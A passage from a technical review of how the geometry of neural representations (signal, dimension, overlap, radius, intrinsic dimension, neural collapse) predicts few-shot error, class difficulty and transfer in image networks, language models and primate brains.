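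In the formula, this results from unequal radii. With one example per class, the predicted accuracy is below 50% only if the squared radius of the tested class exceeds the other's by more than the squared distance between the centers, so plumbago must be the more spread-out class. The difference in radius needn't be large when the centers are close. With a dimension of 35 and no overlap, the formula reproduces both accuracies if plumbago's radius is 11% larger and the squared distance between the centers is 0.16 times prairie gentian's squared radius. With five examples per class, the same geometry would give 91% and 73%, because the bias shrinks as the number of examples grows.

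A larger radius does less harm when the centers are far apart. African violet has a much larger radius than oxeye daisy, but the signal is also large, and the classifier still recognized 93% of the African violets from one example. Purple finch and goldfinch have a large signal and nearly equal radii, and accuracy on purple finches was 98%.

### Layers of a network and areas of the macaque brain

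Sorscher and colleagues measured 100 classes at each layer of VGG19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. Few-shot error fell fairly steadily across the layers, but for different reasons at different depths. In the early layers, the signal stayed roughly constant while the dimension rose steeply and the signal-noise overlap fell. In the last few layers, the signal rose sharply, the dimension dropped again and the overlap grew slightly.

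This seems to conflict with the results of Cohen and colleagues, whose effective dimension was high for raw pixels and fell with depth. But the two measures of dimension differ on raw images. The participation ratio of a class of raw images is low, probably because a few broad patterns of light and dark carry most of the variance. Effective dimension also counts the many directions with less variance when a class is large.

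Sorscher and colleagues also applied the formula to recordings from macaques viewing 50 computer-generated images of each of 64 objects on natural backgrounds. The recordings came from 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex and 88 in V4, an intermediate visual area. The formula again predicted which pairs were hard. Five-shot accuracy was 69% in V4 and 84% in the inferotemporal cortex, compared with 80% for AlexNet and 93% for ResNet-50 on the same images. AlexNet reached 94% on ImageNet photographs, so the artificial images probably lowered accuracy on the monkey recordings too.

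The networks and the macaque had similar accuracies but different geometry. Dimension in the networks peaked at about the layer that best predicts activity in V4, while in the macaque it was lowest in V4 and then rose. V4 also had higher overlap than the matching network layer, but its larger signal made up for both the low dimension and the higher overlap.

The smaller number of recording sites in V4 explains little of this. With 50 images, the sampling formula for the participation ratio predicts that a true dimension of 20 would appear as 12.3 with 88 sites and 13.2 with 168. Sorscher and colleagues also reduced the network activations to the same number of dimensions as the recordings, and got consistent results with estimators of intrinsic dimension. The first step of the comparison is weaker because they simulated the first visual area, V1, with a bank of image filters.

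### Human brain scans

St-Yves and colleagues tested the formula on eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, most of them three times, in a brain scanner. The scanner measured blood oxygen in cubes of tissue 1.8 millimeters wide, each containing many neurons. An activation vector here lists the responses of all the cubes in one visual area.

For 12 broad categories, such as food, vehicles and sports, they estimated the geometry from about 90% of each person's images and used the rest to train and test five-shot classifiers. This split makes the test cleaner because an unusual photograph can't affect both the measured geometry and the error. The SNR still predicted the error for each pair of categories very accurately.

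To compare more classes, they trained a network to predict each person's brain responses and fed it ImageNet images that nobody had viewed in the scanner. The predicted responses, which lack the random variation between viewings, had a much higher SNR than the measured ones. The differences between brain areas followed a similar pattern in both.

In the brain, the SNR had a correlation of 0.48 with the signal and −0.25 with dimension. In the first half of the layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50, its correlation with the signal was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, and its correlation with dimension was 0.40. So the brain areas with better few-shot accuracy tended to have a larger signal, while the early and middle network layers improved mainly by raising dimension.

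The negative correlation in the brain is consistent with the formula because average signal tends to fall as average dimension rises. In the brain, the loss of signal had a larger effect than the gain in dimension.

Within a single brain area, the two quantities varied much more independently from pair to pair, so their definitions don't force this trade-off. The trade-off also appeared in networks with shuffled weights, so training doesn't create it. St-Yves and colleagues suspect that it is a general property of such clouds in high-dimensional spaces, but they have no proof.

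| System | Early stages | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained image networks | Dimension rises; signal is flat or falls | Signal rises; dimension falls |
| Macaque | Dimension falls from V1 to V4 | Dimension rises from V4 to the inferotemporal cortex |
| Human | Signal rises; dimension falls | Signal and dimension offset each other; SNR barely changes |

The human data lack the late rise in dimension that the macaque data show. This could be due to differences in species, in how the areas were defined, or in the method of measurement. A scanner averages over all the neurons in each cube of brain tissue, which hides some of the directions in which their activity varies. Both studies found that the brain does not have the steep early rise in dimension seen in artificial networks.

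### Reasoning rules and language-model concepts

The formula also works for classes that aren't objects. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) used abstract rules as classes. Each input was a row of three panels of simple shapes, and a rule governed one attribute along the row, such as keeping the number of shapes constant.

They trained four kinds of network on 35 of 40 rules and tested them on the other five, repeating this for 15 random choices of the five. In each trial, the network received a row that followed one of the new rules and had to pick which of two other rows followed the same rule. It chose the row whose activation vector was closer to the first row's. This is one-shot classification, with the two candidate rows as the examples.

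Shang and colleagues tested 300 ordered pairs of rules in each network, with 500 trials per pair. The measured errors were close to the predicted curve in all four networks. The paper shows the fit in plots but doesn't summarize it in a single number.

The signal largely explained which types of rule were hard. In the most accurate network, the Scattering Compositional Learner, progression rules had the largest signal and the lowest error. In the other three networks, arithmetic rules had the smallest signal and the highest error, even though their dimension was relatively high.

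Arithmetic rules were hard only when the networks had not been trained on them. After training on them, all four networks made far fewer errors on unseen rows that followed arithmetic rules than on rows that followed logical rules. So a class can be easy for a trained readout but hard for a few-shot classifier.

Shang and colleagues also gave 25 people trials from 13 pairs of rules. The people made errors on 27.0% of the trials and the Scattering Compositional Learner on 26.8%. Across the 13 pairs, the rank correlation between the people's errors and the network's errors was 0.62. The network's errors correlated more strongly, at 0.90, with how long people took to answer.

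As training increased the signal for held-out rules, their dimension tended to fall. Shang and colleagues argue that networks squeeze new rules into the few directions that distinguish the training rules. The evidence varies a lot by network, so this explanation is doubtful as a general mechanism. It fits the Scattering Compositional Learner well. In that network, the average rank correlation between signal and dimension during training was −0.77, and the correlation between the signal and the alignment of new rules with the training directions was 0.90. For ResNet-50, these correlations were only −0.12 and 0.01.

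*Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky, 2024) applied the theory to few-shot classification of concepts at different layers of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. It confirmed that the theory also applies to text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors. The geometry changed across layers in ways the paper describes as unique to language models, so the pattern across layers in image networks may not carry over.

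### Which of its own classes a network gets wrong

Some classes are much harder than others even for a readout trained on hundreds of images per class, as they are for a few-shot classifier. Several studies compare each class's geometry with its test accuracy within a single trained network.

*Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (2024) did this for 11 models, using the covariance eigenvalues of each class. Most individual eigenvalues correlated negatively with class accuracy. The strongest correlation in each model averaged −0.69, although picking the best of many eigenvalues somewhat flatters this figure. The study then summarized the eigenvalues of each class with a curve,

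$$\lambda_i=a\,i^{-b},$$

where $a$ sets their overall scale and $b$ how fast they decline. The scale correlated with accuracy at −0.68 on average, and the rate of decline only weakly.

On this curve, the squared radius is proportional to $a$ at a given $b$, while the participation ratio depends only on $b$. The result suggests that the size of a class predicts its accuracy much better than its dimension does. The radius here is not divided by any distance. A correlation of −0.68 accounts for just under half of the variation in accuracy between classes.

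Avidan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their test with 1,000 ImageNet classes. When the classes were grouped by radius, average accuracy fell from 100% in the group with the smallest radii to 61% in the group with the largest. But accuracy also varied widely between classes of about the same radius, whereas a model that treats classes as round clouds predicts differences of only about 1% to 3%. Their random rotations showed that both the size and the direction of a class's variation matter.

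Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found a clearer result for dimension, which they measured differently. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Generalized Biases of DNNs through the Intrinsic Dimensions*, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of each class from the distances between neighboring points. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on four image datasets, ten times each with different random seeds. Within each network, classes with a higher intrinsic dimension had lower accuracy, and the correlation was strongest in the last hidden layer. They show the correlation coefficients only in plots.

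Higher dimension was thus associated with more errors here. This doesn't conflict with the SNR formula, in which the benefit of higher dimension fades when there are hundreds of examples. But the correlation doesn't separate the effect of dimension from that of radius. A class with very varied images may have both a high dimension and a large radius, and the radius could be lowering its accuracy.

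In an earlier study, *Predicting and Enhancing the Fairness of DNNs with the Curvature* (Ma, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), the same group fitted a curved surface to each point and its 40 nearest neighbors, then averaged the curvature over the class. In 13 models trained on each of three datasets, classes with higher curvature tended to have lower accuracy, but only curvature measured in the last hidden layer predicted accuracy reliably.

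The CIFAR-100 results provide most of the evidence, because the other two datasets have only ten classes each. With ten classes, a correlation must exceed 0.63 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, while with 100 classes 0.20 is enough. All 13 models showed a marked negative correlation on CIFAR-100, but these results are not independent, because the same classes tend to be hard for different networks.

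It is less certain that the measure captures curvature. A quadratic surface in $m$ dimensions has $m(m+1)/2$ coefficients, so 40 neighbors can determine it only for $m$ up to 8. In a layer with hundreds of features, 40 neighbors usually spread over many more than 8 directions. The measure may therefore reflect the size and shape of the neighborhoods as much as their curvature.

Ma and colleagues also followed two networks through training on two ten-class datasets. As training went on, a class's accuracy correlated less strongly with its separation from the other classes and more strongly with its curvature. This may be because training pushes all the classes apart, so the remaining differences in accuracy depend more on the classes' shapes.

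### Predicting an error or explaining it

These results are predictions only in a loose sense. Sorscher and colleagues calculated the SNR from 500 labeled images per class to predict the error of a classifier trained on five per class. Anyone with 500 labeled images per class could measure that error directly, by training on five and testing on the other 495, or train a better classifier on all of them. The formula is of little use with only five images per class, because the participation ratio estimated from five points can't exceed 4, while the classes in ResNet-50 have a dimension of about 35.

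Some rougher forecasts need no labeled images of the new classes. One uses the number of links between two classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. St-Yves and colleagues found that, in every brain area they studied, five-shot error fell as this number grew. It makes sense that a classifier would confuse two kinds of gull more often than a gull and a pizza.

Measuring the geometry reveals the cause of an error and makes it possible to calculate the error for any number of examples without a new experiment. The table applies the formula to three invented pairs of classes with the same one-shot error on the tested class. For each pair, both signal-noise overlaps have the value shown, and the noise-noise overlap is zero.

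| Main cause of error | Signal | Dimension | Overlap | Radius relative to the other class | 1 example | 5 examples | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dimension | 0.5 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 16% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Overlap | 0.5 | 100 | 0.026 | 1 | 16% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Unequal radii | 0.7 | 35 | 0 | 1.25 | 16% | Almost 0 | 0 |

The three pairs have similar one-shot errors but call for different treatment. A few more examples nearly eliminate the error for the first and third pairs. For the second, the error never falls below 6.1%, however many images one collects, and reducing it further requires a classifier that gives less weight to the directions of overlap, such as Fisher's discriminant. For the third pair, shifting the boundary to allow for the difference in radius would reduce the one-shot error to about 2% without new images, if the radii are known from elsewhere.

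Changes to the network itself are harder to plan this way, because the quantities in the formula don't vary independently. In the data of St-Yves and colleagues, signal and dimension together accounted for 97% of the variation in overlap. Raising the signal will therefore usually also alter the dimension and the overlap, so we can tell whether few-shot learning has become easier only from the resulting SNR.

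## Dimension, within-class spread and test accuracy

The signal-to-noise ratio predicts errors between particular classes. Researchers have also tried to rank whole networks and datasets by a single measure of dimension or spread. Difficulty here means test error on the classes a network trained on. The network has usually seen hundreds of examples of each class, so the advantage of high dimension in few-shot learning should matter little.

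### Intrinsic dimension across ImageNet networks

The best-known result comes from *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019), which applied the TwoNN estimator to 14 ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. The study first estimated the intrinsic dimension of the seven largest ImageNet classes across the layers, using 500 images of each. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the average estimate for a class rose to between 100 and 120 about 20% to 40% of the way through the network, then fell, often to around 10 in the output layer.

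True intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, so the early rise in the estimate must come from changes in the cloud's proportions. Ansuini and colleagues tested one such explanation on MNIST handwritten digits, where a small network had shown no early rise. They shifted the brightness of each image by a random amount, which stretched the data along one direction and lowered the estimate for the raw images from about 13 to 3. The network still reached about 98% accuracy, but the estimate rose in the early layers before falling. Early layers therefore seem to shrink strong variation that is irrelevant to the label. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives a similar account of the rise, although the estimate fell steadily with depth in its convolutional networks, which were trained on artificial data.

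To compare the networks, Ansuini and colleagues then took about 2,000 training images from all the ImageNet classes and estimated the dimension of their representations in each network's last hidden layer. The estimates ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Networks with lower dimension tended to be more accurate. The correlation between dimension and top-5 error, the share of test images whose true class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes, was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 within the ResNets.

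Two controls suggest that training on meaningful labels produces the low final dimension. In VGG-16 with random weights, the estimated dimension hardly changed across layers. The small digit network trained on randomly shuffled labels fit every training example, but the estimated dimension rose in the second half of the network and came close to the maximum the output layer allows.

The shuffled-label result may not hold for larger networks or other measures. Stephenson and colleagues found that a VGG-16 did compress its training classes in the last layers as it memorized random labels. They grouped the images by training label and computed dimension from anchor points, so the two studies measured different things.

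### What the correlation measures

A sample of 2,000 images from 1,000 classes has about two images per class, so for many images at least one of the two nearest neighbors must belong to another class. If the nearest neighbor shares the image's class and the second doesn't, the TwoNN ratio divides a between-class distance by a within-class distance. Tighter or better-separated classes raise this ratio and lower the estimated dimension, even if the shape of each class stays the same.

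An estimate of 25 corresponds to an average log ratio of only 0.04, so a small change in the ratios can lower it substantially. If the ratio grows by 15% for a quarter of the images, the average rises to 0.075 and the estimate falls to about 13. That drop is nearly as large as the whole difference between AlexNet and ResNet-152. The correlation may therefore partly reflect the spread of classes relative to their separation. One finding suggests that this is not the full explanation. The estimate for VGG-16's last hidden layer stayed stable when Ansuini and colleagues changed the number of images, even though a larger sample gives each image more neighbors from its own class.

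Architecture is another confound. AlexNet's error is nearly twice that of the next-worst network, which strengthens the overall correlation. The relation also held within the VGG networks, however. The ResNets differ in depth, and depth alone predicts their accuracy almost as well as dimension does. The logarithm of the number of layers has a correlation of −0.95 with top-5 error, based on the error rates that PyTorch lists for the five ResNets.

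The width of the last hidden layer is a less likely explanation. This layer has 512 features in the two smallest ResNets and 2,048 in the other three, yet the estimated dimension was lower in the wider networks. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, also found that networks can keep most of their accuracy with far fewer features. They projected the features of trained networks onto random directions and trained a new linear classifier on the result. Reducing a ResNet-50 from 2,048 features to 128 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 82.4% to 80.2%. Reducing an image transformer from 768 features to 64 lowered its accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes by 0.7 percentage points.

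The choice of dimension measure matters more. Ansuini and colleagues also counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance. In VGG-16's last hidden layer, the count was about 200, while the TwoNN estimate was about 18. The count also changed across the layers in much the same way in trained and untrained networks. They concluded that lowering the intrinsic dimension, without necessarily flattening the manifolds, is the key to making classes linearly separable. As with the coiled curve, though, a class can have a low intrinsic dimension and still be hard to separate linearly.

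This mismatch between TwoNN and a linear measure can be reconciled with the link that Schulte and Rügamer found between neighbor-based estimates and the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues. A 90% cutoff counts many directions with little variance, while entropy gives those directions little weight. Language models provide a further reason not to take the estimates literally. Their possible inputs are finite sequences from a finite vocabulary, so the activation vectors form a countable set of points, whose true dimension is zero in every layer.

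Yadav, by contrast, found higher-dimensional outputs in the more accurate networks. Both studies pooled the classes, but TwoNN uses only the nearest neighbors of each image, so it can give a low estimate for tight classes with widely spread centers, even when the classes together occupy many directions. A claim that accurate networks have "low-dimensional representations" is therefore incomplete without the estimator and the sample.

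### Does the relation hold within one architecture?

In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained only ResNet-18s, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so that architecture would not vary. They varied dropout, which switches off random features during training, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Every network classified all its training images correctly. The researchers then applied TwoNN to validation images, which the networks had not trained on.

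Stronger regularization lowered the dimension of the last layer, and networks with a lower dimension there tended to be more accurate. They also tended to have a higher peak dimension, which occurred after the first block of layers. The ratio of the peak to the final dimension was clearly related to accuracy.

The relation no longer held when regularization became too strong. Beyond the best setting, the last-layer dimension kept falling and training accuracy stayed nearly perfect, but validation accuracy and the peak dimension both dropped. Brown and colleagues suggest that the early layers no longer extracted enough varied features. So the correlation holds within one architecture over the usual range of settings, but minimizing the last-layer dimension doesn't maximize accuracy.

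They also trained 16 small transformers on modular division, a task that produces grokking. The last-layer dimension dropped suddenly when validation accuracy rose. Its minimum averaged 8.5 in networks that generalized and 16.2 in those that did not within 40,000 training steps. In some runs with little training data, the dimension first rose sharply as grokking began. *Two Speeds of Learning* found that features start improving before test accuracy does, so a sudden drop in the TwoNN estimate may come after feature learning has begun.

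A recent attempt to explain the correlation is less convincing than the data. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, report a strong relation between last-layer dimension and generalization across vision and language models, and derive a bound on the gap between the true loss and the average loss on $n$ examples. The main term is proportional to

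$$n^{-1/d},$$

where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations. This is roughly the rate at which a sample fills in the distribution it came from. In earlier layers, the term also includes a factor for how strongly the rest of the network amplifies small differences. At the output there is no later layer to amplify anything, which, in their view, is why the final dimension predicts performance well.

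The bound applies only to a network fixed before the $n$ examples are drawn. For such a network with a bounded loss, an elementary bound already shows that the average loss on the examples approaches the true loss at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. With $n=10{,}000$, that rate is 0.01, while the bound's $n^{-1/12}$ is 0.46, which is much looser. The bound also doesn't cover the gap between training and test loss, because training adjusts the network to its training examples.

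### The dimension of image datasets

A dataset also has a dimension $d$ before any network processes it. In theory, learning should be harder when $d$ is high, because the distance from a new image to the nearest of $N$ training images is typically proportional to $N^{-1/d}$.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested how the number of training images a network needs depends on the images' intrinsic dimension. They used a generative network that turns 128 input numbers into a picture of a chosen class. They varied 16, 32, 64 or all 128 of the inputs and fixed the rest, which set the maximum dimension of each set of pictures. They then trained ResNet-18s to tell two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, apart in these pictures until the networks had fully learned the training set. When more inputs varied, the networks needed more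 pictures to reach the same test error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels on a side had little effect, so the number of pixels mattered much less than the number of ways the images could vary.

Varying more inputs also makes the pictures more diverse, so the spread of each class probably grew with its dimension. The same objection applies to a second experiment, in which Pope and colleagues added random noise in 256 to 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10 images. The number of images needed mostly increased with the dimension of the noise, but the noise also made the original images harder to see.

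Across four real datasets, the number of training images needed broadly increased with estimated dimension, as expected. For random pairs of classes, the estimated dimension was about 11 for MNIST, 13 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 18 for CIFAR-10 and 22 for ImageNet, all at the same image size. However, some of the curves crossed when there were few training images.

The dimension estimates themselves are unreliable. In a test with 10,000 generated basenji pictures, the maximum-likelihood estimator gave a dimension of 19 when 16 of the generator's inputs varied, 28 when 32 varied, 32 when 64 varied and 31 when 128 varied, so it could not distinguish the last two sets. With 256 dimensions of noise added to CIFAR-10, the estimate was at most 28.

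Other estimators even rank the datasets differently:

| Estimator | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, 5 neighbors | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Maximum likelihood, corrected for curvature and density | 25 | 21 | 93 | 96 |
| Distances along a neighbor graph | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

MNIST is the easiest of the four datasets to classify, but TwoNN gives it the highest dimension. Pope and colleagues prefer the maximum-likelihood estimator because it was the most accurate on generated images whose maximum dimension was known. That is a sound reason, but it means the relation between dimension and difficulty across datasets depends on using the right estimator.

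CIFAR-100 shows that dimension alone doesn't predict test accuracy. Its estimated dimension is slightly lower than CIFAR-10's, but the best accuracy at the time was 93.5%, compared with 99.4% for CIFAR-10. The two datasets contain similar photographs, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

### Dimension and entanglement

Datasets with higher dimension often have more tangled classes, so it is hard to isolate which property makes them difficult by comparing existing datasets. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, varied the two separately. They define entanglement as the number of connected flat pieces needed to form a boundary between two classes, so linearly separable classes have an entanglement of one.

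In their first experiment, the classes were two intertwined spirals in a plane, and lengthening the spirals increased the entanglement. They raised the intrinsic dimension by giving every point up to ten random coordinates that carried no information about its class. They raised only the number of features by adding coordinates that were always zero. They then mixed all the coordinates with a random rotation. For each combination, they measured how many training examples a network needed to reach a set accuracy.

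The effect of dimension depended on the entanglement:

| Length of the spirals | Additional examples needed per added dimension |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1.25 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1.75 | 15.8 |
| 2.0 | 32.9 |

For the three shortest spirals, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The coordinates that were always zero had no significant effect either. A second experiment, with classes on either side of a staircase-shaped boundary, showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Each added dimension required about 3 more examples when the staircase had one step and about 8 when it had five.

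Kienitz and colleagues conclude that entanglement is by far the more important factor. In a simple regression without interactions for the spiral experiment, each unit of entanglement is associated with 168 additional examples and each dimension with 10. But the spirals' length varied by only one unit while the dimension varied by ten, so the effects over the full ranges tested were about 168 and 100 examples, which are much closer than the coefficients. The evidence for an interaction between entanglement and dimension is stronger than the evidence that entanglement matters far more.

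They then tested real images of the digits 8 and 9 from SVHN and of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. To reduce entanglement, they replaced the images nearest the boundary with noisy copies of images from the interior of each class. To raise dimension, they added up to 150 dimensions of noise. With all the original cats and dogs, the fitted share of the training set that a network needed rose from about 9% without noise to 14% with the most noise. Once they had replaced enough boundary images, the noise no longer had a significant effect. However, replacing images with copies also makes a class less varied, so this experiment separates entanglement from dimension less cleanly than the spirals do.

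### Natural and medical images

Medical images are another case where similar dimensions go with very different errors. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) compared four natural image datasets with seven radiology datasets, including brain scans with and without tumors. They trained six kinds of convolutional network on two-class tasks, using 500 to 1,750 images, until each network fit its training set.

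Within each group of datasets, test loss tended to rise with the dimension of the data. But at the same dimension and number of training images, networks usually did much worse on medical images, and their loss rose more steeply with dimension.

Konz and Mazurowski suggest that the difference comes from label sharpness, $K$, which for two classes is the reciprocal of the smallest distance between two sampled images with different labels. It was about 2.5 times as high for medical images. This makes sense, because a small tumor can change the label of a scan while leaving nearly all of its pixels the same. Their formula for the test loss $L$ is approximately

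$$\log L\approx-\frac{1}{d}\log N+\log K+\text{constant}.$$

With 1,750 training images, doubling the dimension from 11 to 22 would raise the predicted loss by 40%, and multiplying the sharpness by 2.5 would raise it by 150%. The formula helps explain why the loss is higher for medical images. It doesn't explain the steeper rise they found in the logarithm of the loss, because $\log K$ shifts the whole curve upward without changing its slope. They acknowledge that other differences between the two kinds of image could be involved.

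The same study found that test loss rose with the dimension of the last hidden layer, which extends Ansuini and colleagues' result to more datasets. Part of this relation may come from the images themselves. The last layer's dimension was usually no higher than the raw data's. In their separate study of individual layers, Konz and Mazurowski also found a correlation of 0.89 between a dataset's dimension and the peak dimension inside the networks. A dataset that is hard to learn can therefore produce both a high dimension and a high loss.

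The rise and fall across layers also depended on the kind of image. The peak came on average 57% of the way through networks trained on natural images and 35% of the way through those trained on medical images. For prostate scans it came almost at the start, with hardly any rise before it.

### Spread relative to separation

Label sharpness depends on a single pair of images, while two other measures compare the spread of whole classes with the distances between their centers. Both come from research on neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. In neural collapse, as training continues after a network has learned nearly every training image, the activation vectors of each class in the feature layer move toward their center, and the centers move to equal distances from one another.

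The usual measure of the shrinking is NC1. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the average covariance matrix within the classes and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance matrix of the $K$ class centers. Then

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac1K\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions in which it isn't zero. Class-distance normalized variance (CDNV), which Tomer Galanti, András György and Marcus Hutter introduced in 2021, uses one pair of classes at a time:

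$$\mathrm{CDNV}_{ab}=\frac{R_a^2+R_b^2}{2\,\|\mathbf{c}_a-\mathbf{c}_b\|^2}.$$

CDNV is the average of the inverse signals of the two classes. If the classes have equal radii, they have the same signal $S$, and CDNV is $1/S$.

NC1 is an inverse signal too, but it counts only variation in the directions that separate the centers. Suppose that all the centers are a distance $\Delta$ apart. The matrix $\Sigma_B$ then has $K-1$ equal eigenvalues of $\Delta^2/2K$, and if a fraction $\phi$ of the within-class variance lies in the space that the centers span,

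$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{2\phi}{S}.$$

For two classes, NC1 equals $2/d'^2$, where $d'$ is the distance between the centers in standard deviations along the line joining them. In the earlier example with a signal of 0.5 and 2% of the variance along that line, CDNV is 2, which suggests heavily overlapping classes, but NC1 is 0.08 and a prototype classifier that knows the centers misclassifies only 0.6% of points. Neither measure depends on how many directions the variation fills, so neither can replace dimension in predicting few-shot error.

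On held-out images, lower NC1 should therefore go with higher accuracy almost by definition. NC1 is more convenient to measure on training images, but it becomes uninformative there once the network has learned them. For two normally distributed classes with an NC1 of 0.02, the predicted error is below one in a million. Further training can make NC1 many times smaller without changing any prediction on the training set, so networks trained for different lengths of time can have very different training NC1 and nearly the same test accuracy.

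Memorization is a more serious problem, because a network can have a low spread among its training images and still have poor test accuracy. Stephenson and colleagues showed this with a network trained on random labels. Brown and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring validation images, which may be why they found a relation among networks that all had perfect training accuracy.

Complete collapse may not be desirable for the classes a network trains on. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) argues that networks generalize better when they separate subgroups within a class, and this separation would disappear if the class shrank to a point. Its experiments address the confounds more thoroughly than a comparison of published networks can, because they use 192 settings for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying eight factors that include depth, width, learning rate and weight decay.

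Dimension also changes during training. In a VGG-16 that Ansuini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the estimated dimension in the last layer dropped sharply at first and then slowly rose. An earlier study of training with wrong labels had treated such a rise as a sign of overfitting, but this network did not overfit substantially.

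## When compressed classes transfer worse to new ones

A network needs only the directions in activation space that distinguish its training classes to classify them. If training removes the other directions, test accuracy can stay high while linear probes do badly on new classes, which may differ along the removed directions. Chou and colleagues tested whether the geometry of the training classes predicts this failure.

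### The CIFAR-10 sweep

The researchers trained nine convolutional networks from scratch on CIFAR-10: three ResNets, three VGG networks, MobileNet, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121. Four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds gave up to 48 versions of each. They trained all nine with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and repeated the sweep for five with AdamW, another common training method. All the networks they kept classified more than 99% of their training images correctly and had similar test accuracy, yet the accuracy of linear probes on CIFAR-100 varied by tens of percentage points.

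Chou and colleagues then computed 18 measures from CIFAR-10 images alone and correlated each with probe accuracy, separately for each architecture and training method. Two more comparisons used probes on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels a side, for a total of 16. The table summarizes the correlations for eight of the measures, using values from their conference poster. Numerical rank is the number of covariance eigenvalues that are at least a thousandth of the largest.

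| Measure on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within a class | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
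| Test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

Effective dimension and utility correlated clearly and positively with transfer in all 16 comparisons. The participation ratio did nearly as well in most comparisons, but its correlation fell to 0.20 for EfficientNet and 0.24 for VGG-19 when they were trained with AdamW. Measuring the geometry on training images instead of test images gave similarly strong correlations.

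Test accuracy was an inconsistent predictor of transfer. Among VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, higher CIFAR-10 accuracy went with worse transfer (a correlation of −0.96), but among ResNet-18 networks trained with AdamW, it went with better transfer (0.76). Someone choosing a network wouldn't know in advance which relationship to expect.

Compression hurt transfer here when classes varied along fewer directions, not when they were smaller. Effective radius correlated negatively with transfer in 13 of the 16 comparisons, so networks with relatively smaller classes tended to transfer better. The average distance within a class seems to contradict this, but it isn't normalized, so it also grows when a network produces larger activations.

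The correlations don't show that raising the dimension of the old classes would improve transfer. The sweep varied learning rate and weight decay, which may affect geometry and transfer separately. The 48 networks for each architecture and training method are also not 48 independent tests, because they cover only 16 combinations of these settings, each repeated with three seeds.

### Choosing between published weights

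The second test used pretrained networks from PyTorch's public library, which offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures. The second set is always more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues measured both sets and predicted better transfer for the one with higher effective dimension and higher utility. They made no prediction if either difference was smaller than the combined standard errors. They then trained probes on nine datasets covering pets, flowers, food, wild species, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

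The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time. The paper's text reports 15 pairs of weights with a prediction, but its table has 14, which gives 126 comparisons across nine datasets. The poster includes the missing pair, two versions of ResNeXt-101, for which the prediction was right on five of the nine datasets. Adding this pair brings the total to 97 of 135, or 72%.

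The 37% equals 67 out of 180, which fits a count over all 20 pairs, including those without a prediction. The table covers only 126 comparisons, and on those, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 40 times, or 32%.

ImageNet accuracy did so badly that the opposite choice is a strong competitor to the geometric rule. Always choosing the *less* accurate weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), seven fewer than the geometric rule. The two rules made the same choice for 13 of the 14 pairs. They differed only on two versions of a Wide ResNet, where the geometric rule chose the more accurate weights and was right on eight of nine datasets. The test is good evidence that ImageNet accuracy can mislead, but much weaker evidence that geometry can be used to identify those cases, because only one pair tested that.

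Chou and colleagues also repeated the test with numerical rank, NC1, within-class distance and the participation ratio, alone and in pairs. The success rates ranged from 62% to 76%, so the results do not single out effective dimension and utility.

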